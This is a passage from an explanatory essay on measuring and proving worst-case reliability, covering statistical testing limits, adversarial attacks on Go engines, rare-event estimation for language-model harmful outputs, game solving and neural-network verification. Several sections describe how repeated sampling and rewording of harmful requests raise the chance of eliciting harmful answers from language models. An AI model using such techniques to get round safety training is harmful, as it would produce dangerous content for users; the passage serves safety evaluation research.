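The trials also have to be independent. Two deterministic engines that start from an empty board play the same game every time, so 3,000 games between them count as one trial.

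### A billion hours without a failure

For some systems, the acceptable failure rate is so low that no test could run long enough to confirm it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the best-known target, less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation in civil airliners. This target is reasonable because a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

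The rule of three implies that showing a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets that target fails about once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take 1,141,550 years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still be too few for a precise estimate.

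Evaluators can sometimes speed up the test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years shrink to 1.3 years. They add that the estimate is optimistic because slow systems usually need longer to process each input, and that the evaluator still has to check every answer.

Go engines can play millions of test games, but checking each move is much harder than counting wins. Structure predictors can be tested only against structures that laboratories have solved, of which there were around 100,000 by 2021. Even a flawless record on all of them would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 100,000. At that rate, 6,000 of the 200 million predictions in AlphaFold's public database would be failures, and many proteins in the database are unlike the ones that laboratories have solved.

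Fixing bugs as testing finds them doesn't solve the problem, because the most frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one control system examined by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the bug-removal record of a small test program that 23 bugs would have to be removed to reach the airliner-type target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

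A fix can introduce a new fault. The patch that protected KataGo from the pass attack, for example, made it lose in certain standoffs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the only evident way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a related failure.

### What earlier experience can add

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, and Bayesian statistics allows an evaluator to combine what she already believes with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini start with an evaluator who knows nothing about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, her probability that it will survive a further *t* hours is

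t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without a failure, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running for a billion more.

An evaluator with earlier evidence can do better. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe her initial belief about the failure rate, and the formula becomes

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

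An observer who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a million hours only if she started with a suitable prior belief. One such belief has parameters a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. With these values, she already gave the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test began. The test added only about four percentage points, so nearly all of her confidence came from her initial belief.

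A developer's record with earlier products offers limited support for believing that the next one will succeed. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

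Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, three programs that each fail once in a thousand inputs would all fail together only once in a billion. In experiments, the gain was much smaller, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Different teams trained the Go programs KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, yet all three misjudge rings.

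Since testing can't demonstrate such low failure rates, some industries don't rely on it. The certification guidance for airliner software that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit on the probability of software errors, because no available method could confirm that software met one. British nuclear guidelines did not allow a plant's designers to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged them to add separate safety mechanisms. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing, while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

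### Test miles for driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. They calculated that the cars would have to drive between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety. Test fleets of the time would have needed tens to hundreds of years to cover that distance, even under aggressive assumptions.

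*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a car is at least this safe takes about 275 million miles without a death. Ten million miles without a death would only show that the death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 27 times the benchmark.

A car that exactly matched the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of passing the 275-million-mile test, because it would cause three deaths, on average, over that distance. A car ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time. An evaluator would need far more miles, about 17 billion by the usual statistical standards, to show that a car causes 20% fewer deaths than the benchmark.

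These figures assume that the software stays the same throughout and that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive later. But developers update the software often, and a car tested mainly on dry, wide roads may do worse in snow.

### The limit applies only to the tested inputs

KataGo shows how little a long record can reveal about inputs it doesn't contain. The network that Wang and colleagues beat had trained on about 57 million games. If someone had checked every one and found no game lost to a misjudged ring, the rule of three would have put the rate of such losses at no more than about one in 19 million games. Yet Wang and colleagues' adversary won 97% of its games against that network.

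Nobody carried out this check, and the games weren't a proper test because the network kept changing as it trained and always played itself. But even a perfect test on self-play games would have had the same result. Misjudged rings could have been that rare in self-play, which would make the limit correct for self-play, but the adversary drew its games from a different distribution.

A limit carries over to new conditions only if they don't differ too much from the old ones. If no input is more than *r* times as likely in use as it was in testing, then

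failure rate in use ≤ r × failure rate in testing

For example, if no game were more than *r* = 100 times as likely between amateurs as in self-play, the limit of one in 19 million would become one in 190,000, which is still reassuring. But an adversary can steer almost every game into a position that practically never appeared before, so no useful value of *r* exists for games against an adversary.

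Software engineers knew long before Go programs became strong that they could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Littlewood and Strigini write that this is because there is no measure of how demanding an environment is. An engineer can test a bridge under a heavier load than it will ever carry and reasonably conclude that lighter loads are safe. Software has no such scale because its failures come from particular combinations of events.

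### What a failed attack shows

Ordinary testing reveals little about an adversary's inputs, so an evaluator can also search for failures directly. In a game, this means training an opponent to approximate the best response. Timbers and colleagues do this with search and reinforcement learning, generalising a poker method called local best response.

The trained opponent's results give a lower bound on exploitability, so a failed attack shows only that this method found no weakness with the resources it had.

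*ApproxED* (2023) describes two methods that reduce a player's estimated exploitability by training it against learned best responses, and reports that they outperform earlier methods on various games with continuous strategies. A lower estimate may mean that the player has become harder to exploit, or that the learned opponents are no longer good enough to find its weaknesses.

A failed attack should reassure an evaluator more if the attack is more likely to find a flaw when there is one. Suppose she initially thinks a program has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw. If her attack finds such flaws 80% of the time, a failed attack lowers that probability to 17%. If it finds them only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%.

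An evaluator can estimate how often an attack finds flaws by running it on systems with known flaws. Timbers and colleagues ran a similar test on small games, where they could compute exploitability exactly, and the learned opponent's result converged to the true value. They also showed that the method could exploit an AlphaZero agent in a large game, where no exact value was available. A Go evaluator could first run a new attack on the undefended KataGo of 2022. If the attack misses the ring weakness there, its failure against a newer network is only weak evidence that the newer network is robust.

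A report of a failed attack also needs to state how much computing and evaluator time the attack used. Wang and colleagues' adversary began to win consistently against KataGo with search only near 500 million training steps. A team that had stopped at 250 million could truthfully have reported that its attack on KataGo with search had failed. Evaluator time should be reported because the Go attacks needed close supervision.

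Independent attackers help because they look in different places, and the overlap between the flaws they find gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all flaws, there are 8/0.4 = 20 in total, and six are still unknown. Biologists use this method to count animals. Here it probably underestimates the total, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. A second team adds even less if it uses the same algorithm as the first.

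It also helps to report how the success rate changes as the attacker puts in more effort. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with language models, the programs behind chatbots. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request one time and give a harmful answer the next. For each request, the researchers first took a single answer, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 random answers.

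| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With a single attempt, the models in the second and third rows look equally safe. The ranking of models can also change with the budget, so a result at one budget is a poor guide to results at another. Plotting the success rate across budgets at least shows whether it is still rising.

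Another program judged which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer in about 63% of requests. But Olmo's rate was only 17.9%, which suggests that false alarms are rarer than about one in 50,000, at least on that model's answers. If the judge is about as accurate on the other models, false alarms can't explain most of their much higher rates.

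### Estimating events too rare to sample

An evaluator sometimes needs to know how rare a failure is when she can't run enough tests to see it. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified form of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed small language models with one, two and four layers random text from eight recipes, such as strings of English words, and asked how often each model would produce a particular next token (a word or a piece of one). They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

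Each method could run the model 65,536 times. An evaluator who sampled that many inputs would usually never see the token, and the rule of three would then give her the same upper limit on probability, about one in 22,000, for all of these tokens. To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Even these estimates are rough for the rarest tokens, which would appear only about four times.

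The better methods used importance sampling. The evaluator draws inputs from a different distribution, *q*, which produces the event more often than the original distribution, *p*, and corrects for the difference by giving each hit a weight:

estimated probability = average of (p(x)/q(x)) × (1 if the event occurs on input x, otherwise 0)

Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under *p* but one in a hundred under *q*, and each hit has a weight of 1/10,000. A tester who draws 10,000 samples from *q* sees about 100 hits. Their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives one in a million. With 10,000 samples from *p*, she would most likely have seen no hits.

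Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the score of the target token, to find good choices of *q*. Of their two versions, the one that adjusted the tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the one that took a random walk through whole inputs worked better on the larger ones.

Like an adversarial attack, importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the event. If the search fails, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations without searching. Their main method splits each activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning *n* samples into *n*² artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token.

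This method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than simple sampling. It may have an advantage when inputs that cause a failure are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, but it's easy to estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random.

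Wu and Hilton's experiments had important limits. They drew each input token independently, which produces text unlike anything people write, and they studied single-token outputs, although harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens. They also adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their error measure is undefined when an estimate is zero.

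Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise this last step because a developer wouldn't know the true probabilities. They propose an error measure that allows estimates of zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They also question the assumption that the two parts of an activation are independent, since Wu and Hilton's method only ensures that the parts are uncorrelated. They found that the method tended to overestimate the probability of rare events.

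One method estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten passes each stage, the probability of passing all nine stages is one in a billion, but the method has to observe only one-in-ten events. It varies the copies according to a fitted model of what activations look like, so an inaccurate model can make the estimate wrong.

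When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with the older method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone looking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer the older method, even though it is less accurate.

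### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models they tested. They looked at how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, even if it didn't when first tried, and how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

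Let Q(n) be the chance of a harmful answer that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, suppose one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If this continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 for one request in 10,000 and −1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000.

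Jones and colleagues converted each probability *p* in the test to the score −log(−log p), fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extended the line. Extreme value theory predicts a straight line for many kinds of distribution, but not all.

Researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to make forecasts for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% did. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

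The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual request can tilt it.

Most of the tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test that checked sampled answers for a key word, the method correctly predicted in three-quarters of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

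The forecasts assume that requests in testing and deployment come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their requests to the model. They also compare forecasting with deliberate search, which tends to make different mistakes. Search can find failures too rare to matter, and it can miss common ones if it covers the wrong kind of input.

The method requires a probability for each request, which is usually estimated by sampling many answers. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling instead. They created an unsafe copy of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which made harmful answers more likely, and then weighted the copy's answers by how likely the original model was to give them. The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples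 were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. Their technique requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it when the developer keeps the weights private.

Angell and colleagues then had another language model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. On Qwen2.5-7B, one rewording of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated probability from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. For some requests, the estimates for the original wording were far below one in a billion. Ordinary sampling can't confirm such figures, since 10,000 answers without a harmful one only show that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

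They also used the estimates to forecast the worst request in a new set. They made their estimates on 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the other 70% accurately. But they split the requests at random, so most of the 70% were probably rewordings of questions that also appeared in the 30%. Forecasting would be much harder for an attacker who asks a new kind of question.

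## When can the worst case be proved or checked?

Tests and attacks cover only the inputs that somebody tried, while a proof can cover every input, including the ones an adversary would pick. Researchers have worked out perfect play in a few games, so a program that follows their solution can't lose. Researchers also prove that a neural network's output stays within limits over a whole range of inputs. Where neither kind of proof is feasible, a user can sometimes check each answer before relying on it, even if the system that produced it is unreliable.

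### A program that can't lose at checkers

Marion Tinsley, the greatest checkers player on record, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, but even that record can't rule out a loss in the next game. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The proof includes a strategy that secures at least a draw against any opponent, with either colour, so a program that follows it has an exploitability of zero.

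Solutions of games come in three strengths. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play without a strategy for reaching it. A weak solution adds a strategy from the starting position, and a strong solution gives the result from every legal position. Schaeffer and colleagues found a weak solution to checkers.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. The researchers worked backward from finished games to calculate the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, much as others have built chess tablebases. They also worked forward from the opening position, using a program that built a tree of moves and sent unresolved positions to two solvers until every line needed for the proof ended in a proven result.

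To prove that White can avoid losing at checkers, a program has to consider every Black move but needs only one good White reply to each, so it can skip most lines of play. If every position had eight legal moves, there would be about a billion ways to play ten moves, but only 8^5 = 32,768 in which White sticks to its chosen replies. The forward search in the proof that checkers is a draw examined roughly 10^14 positions, about one in five million of the game's total. The project began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak.

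The guarantee applies only to games in which the program has followed its strategy from the start, and it only rules out a loss. Schaeffer and colleagues note that if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof doesn't necessarily show how to win. A program with a perfect worst case could therefore win fewer games against weak players than an ordinary strong engine.

A computation this long could contain errors. The researchers ran consistency checks throughout, and independent calculations confirmed parts of the work. They also argue that one wrongly evaluated position 40 moves from the start would almost certainly not change the overall result. This supports the claim that checkers is a draw, but it is less reassuring for someone who relies on the program never losing, because if the strategy passes through the wrong position, an opponent who knows about it could steer the game there.

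In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced a similar result for Othello, which has about 10^28 positions and is also a draw. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a five-by-five board is a draw. Unlike the checkers proof, that proof is short enough for a person to check by hand.

### Why chess and Go are out of reach

Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions between 10^40 and 10^50, roughly the square of the number in checkers. The number of positions examined in the checkers search was close to the two-thirds power of the total. If the same relationship held for chess, a proof would have to examine between about 10^27 and 10^33 positions. At a quadrillion positions per second, that would take between 30,000 and 30 billion years. For Go, with about 10^170 positions, the same rule gives about 10^113 positions to examine.

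This extrapolation is crude and probably optimistic. Unlike chess and Go players, checkers players must capture when they can, which cuts down the choices and quickly brings the game into the databases.

### Proving limits on a network's output

Verification tools prove statements about a trained network instead of solving the task it was trained for. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes a range of values through the network in place of a single value. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and the output

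y = ReLU(2a − b) − 0.5

Suppose that *a* and *b* can each be anything from 0 to 0.1.

1. 2a lies between 0 and 0.2, and −b lies between −0.1 and 0.
2. Their sum, 2a − b, lies between −0.1 and 0.2.
3. ReLU turns the negative part into zero, which leaves 0 to 0.2.
4. Subtracting 0.5 gives a *y* between −0.5 and −0.3.

If a negative output means "stop", the network outputs "stop" for every input in this range. Four lines of arithmetic prove this, whereas tests could check only some of the infinitely many inputs.

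Interval arithmetic can also fail to prove true statements. For example, let w = ReLU(2a) − ReLU(2a − b) over the same inputs. Each term lies between 0 and 0.2, so interval arithmetic shows only that w lies between −0.2 and 0.2. But w is never negative. If 2a − b is positive, then w = 2a − (2a − b) = b, and otherwise w = 2a. Interval arithmetic doesn't show this because it bounds the two terms separately, even though both depend on the same a.

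### Why exact answers can take too long

Splitting *w* into two cases gave an exact answer, but each ReLU in a network can double the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 ReLUs, which could require up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, cases. The program extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily lets some ReLUs take impossible values and repairs them one at a time. It splits into cases only when repairs fail, and most ReLUs never need a split.

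Katz and colleagues also state that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore give a fast way to solve thousands of other hard problems, and nobody knows of a fast way to solve any of them. One of these problems, 3-SAT, asks whether true-or-false values can be chosen to satisfy every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks that encode such problems.

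One encoding uses 1 for true and 0 for false. For the condition above, ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so it reaches 1 only if every condition holds. The second, y₂, is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only if each x is exactly 0 or 1. Some input therefore makes y₁ at least 1 and y₂ at most 0 exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

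The competition's 100 networks of this type had up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them within the time limit. NP-completeness describes a verifier's worst case, but typical cases can be much easier.

### What verification tools could handle in 2026

The networks that Katz and colleagues verified came from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and chooses an instruction. They proved, for example, that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. In the original work, checking some properties took days, and other checks never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 test cases built from these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per case.

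The table shows results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines a sharper form of interval arithmetic with case splitting and runs both on a graphics processor.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
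| Medium image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One verification tool settled every case on a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third unsolved on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the functions a network uses, and transformers contain more complicated ones than ReLU. The range of inputs matters too, and for images it is usually tiny. In the transformer cases, each colour value could change by only one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

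Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way. When colour values could change by up to two steps, one network classified 83.5% of ordinary images correctly, and a verification tool proved that 66.0% would be classified correctly under any such change. A wider network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proved share fell to 60.3%, partly because the tool ran out of time on 14% of the images. For changes of up to eight steps, a network of the first design reached only 57.2% accuracy and a proved share of 35.5%.

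Verifiers can have bugs too. When a tool reports that a property fails, it supplies an input that violates the property, and the organisers check this by running the network on that input. A tool that reports that a property holds supplies nothing they can check. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers or for missing or invalid counterexamples, including α,β-CROWN, which received one.

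The transformer cases show how a wrong proof could escape notice. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that the property held in all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported this for 123. ACT may handle these networks unusually well, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, which left little that could expose a false "holds", and ACT received full marks. Ladner and colleagues want to require checkable proofs eventually.

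Even a sound proof is usually about an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Real hardware rounds numbers, so an input that passes in the proof can still fail on the machine if it is very close to a limit.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks because it needs no knowledge of their internals. Its best-known form, which Cohen and others published in 2019, certifies a modified version of a classifier. The modified version adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each, and outputs the most common class.

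Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. If someone alters the image by a distance *d* (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), many noisy copies of the new image could equally have come from the old one. The winning class must therefore keep a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This stays above one half as long as *d* is less than

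R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

which is the radius that *RRISE* (2026) gives. Within it, no alteration can change the result of the vote, whoever makes it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the bound depends on the classifier only through *p*, so it works for any classifier. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives a version that also uses the runner-up's share. If the winner gets 80% of the vote and the runner-up 5%, this raises the radius from 0.84σ to 1.24σ.

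With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Within that radius, an attacker could change one value completely, but a change spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a typical input image would move each by less than 1/255.

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly, so the evaluator estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same class, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ. *RRISE* reports that Cohen and others used up to 100,000 copies per image, and that certifying 50,000 images took over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two GPU-minutes each.

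*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that such certificates can be wrong, usually with a probability below 0.1%. At 0.1%, certifying 50,000 images could produce up to about 50 false certificates. The errors come from the evaluator's random noise, so an attacker can't raise the error rate by choosing a particular image, but may get a false certificate by submitting thousands of images. *LipNeXt* instead builds networks whose outputs can't change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes, so their certificates don't depend on chance.

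*RRISE* reduces the computation by training a second network to predict the result of the vote, then correcting its predictions with conformal calibration. The usual guarantee of conformal calibration fails when an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Turning an explanation of a network into a proof

A proof could also be shorter if its author understood how the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the calculations inside a trained network as an algorithm that a person can follow. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to build proofs from such explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

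Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A trained network gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the number with the most weight. They tried 102 ways of turning this simple explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain level.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
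|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's three main parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the calculations within the parts | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify further | 2 million | 28.3% |

There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The proof in the second row covers all of them by running the network only on simplified inputs with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues showed that if the network is right on every simplified version of an input, it is also right on the original. This reduced the proof's computation by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

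Proofs that needed less computation gave much weaker guarantees. They replace parts of the network with simple approximations, each of which leaves a small error with no understood pattern. These errors mostly stay small in the real network, but a proof must cover the case where they combine in the most damaging way. Over several steps, this worst-case error can grow until the proof guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues call this the main obstacle, and the small network they studied had only one layer.

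The results concern average accuracy over all inputs, each equally likely. A proof of 95.3% accuracy allows about 790,000 wrong answers, although the networks gave only about 13,000 on average. A user who needs the right answer on a particular input would have to know whether the proof covered that input.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tested the approach on 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. For about half, the proof guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy. For the others, it guaranteed 0%, and many of these turned out to work differently from the explanation, so the proof also served as a test of the explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification tools to find parts of a network that provably behave as claimed over a continuous range of inputs.

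These methods are still far from working on large networks. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), verifying a large general system would take much more understanding than researchers now have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that explanations often cover only one of several mechanisms behind a behaviour.

### Writing down what counts as right

Every proof needs a specification, an exact statement of what counts as acceptable behaviour. The collision-avoidance rule was easy to write because it compares the network's inputs, which are distances, angles and speeds, with fixed limits.

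The standard "never blunder" is harder to use in Go. A blunder is exactly defined as a move that turns a won position into a lost one, but determining whether a position is won requires knowing how perfect play would end, which amounts to solving the game. Tseng and colleagues' criterion is that a program shouldn't make losing mistakes an ordinary person would avoid. It doesn't require perfect play, but it does require a formula for what an ordinary person would do, which nobody has.

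A protein's correct shape is an empirical fact. No formula short of a full physical simulation derives it from the amino-acid sequence, and researchers can't run exact simulations of whole proteins. Some proteins also have no single shape, so a correct fold doesn't always exist.

Developers can still specify some of the behaviour they want. A Go network should give a board and its mirror image the same value, and a predicted protein shouldn't contain overlapping atoms. The competition's newest file format can express rules that compare a network's outputs on two inputs, including the mirror rule. However, a network can satisfy such a rule and still give both inputs the wrong value. The consistency checks on chess engines have the same limitation.

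Most of the competition's image cases use another substitute, the requirement that small changes to an image must not change its label. A network can meet this requirement even if the original label is wrong, and one of the transformers in the table labels only 60% of ordinary images correctly. The requirement also suits Go badly, because moving one stone can reverse the correct result, so a program that always gave similar boards similar values would sometimes be wrong.

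The specifications for the sentence classifiers may not fully capture what sentences mean. One classifier has to recognise when a person asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers reworded each question in several ways, converted each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The specification requires the classifier to give the right class everywhere in the box. But part of the box probably corresponds to no real sentence, and a wording that nobody thought of may lie outside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* raises a similar difficulty for AI systems that act in the world, because their surroundings may be impossible to describe formally.

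### Checking the answer instead of the system

A user who can check every answer doesn't need a guarantee about the system that produces it. If the check catches every mistake, the worst outcome is that the system provides no answer.

Mathematics comes closest to allowing the worst case to be proved or checked. Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A small core program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. A reader needs to trust only the kernel, the basic assumptions that the proof uses, and the statement of the theorem.

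At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in ordinary mathematical prose, so human graders had to read their proofs. Harmonic also reported five solutions from its program Aristotle, which wrote its non-geometry proofs in Lean, and Lean's kernel checked those proofs. In January 2026, Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together produced a Lean proof for problem 728 in a well-known collection of questions by Paul Erdős.

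A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 because there are no negative natural numbers, so a − b + b = a doesn't always hold. In November 2025, Aristotle proved the listed version of another Erdős problem, number 124. Mathematicians then noticed that this version left out a condition from the original conjecture, which made it follow from a known result, so the proof was valid but didn't settle the harder original question.

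Someone who can read the theorem but not the proof can still spot such a mismatch, and a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof. Checking the theorem is harder when it relies on many new definitions, because each one could have the same kind of mismatch.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, an entry in the verification competition, in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. It finished second and received no penalties. In 1,161 main-track cases, it found that a property fails, and anyone can check those results without trusting the AI-written code by running the network on the input Vibecheck supplied. Its 1,947 "holds" results still depend on that code being right.

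### Experiments and game searches as checks

Researchers can check a protein design by experiment. To find a protein that binds a drug, they can make the candidates and measure which ones bind. If a design program succeeds with 5% of its candidates, testing 96 of them gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. The program's worst designs waste only the work of making them. This is how AlphaFold 3 could help design the exatecan-binding protein despite its errors elsewhere.

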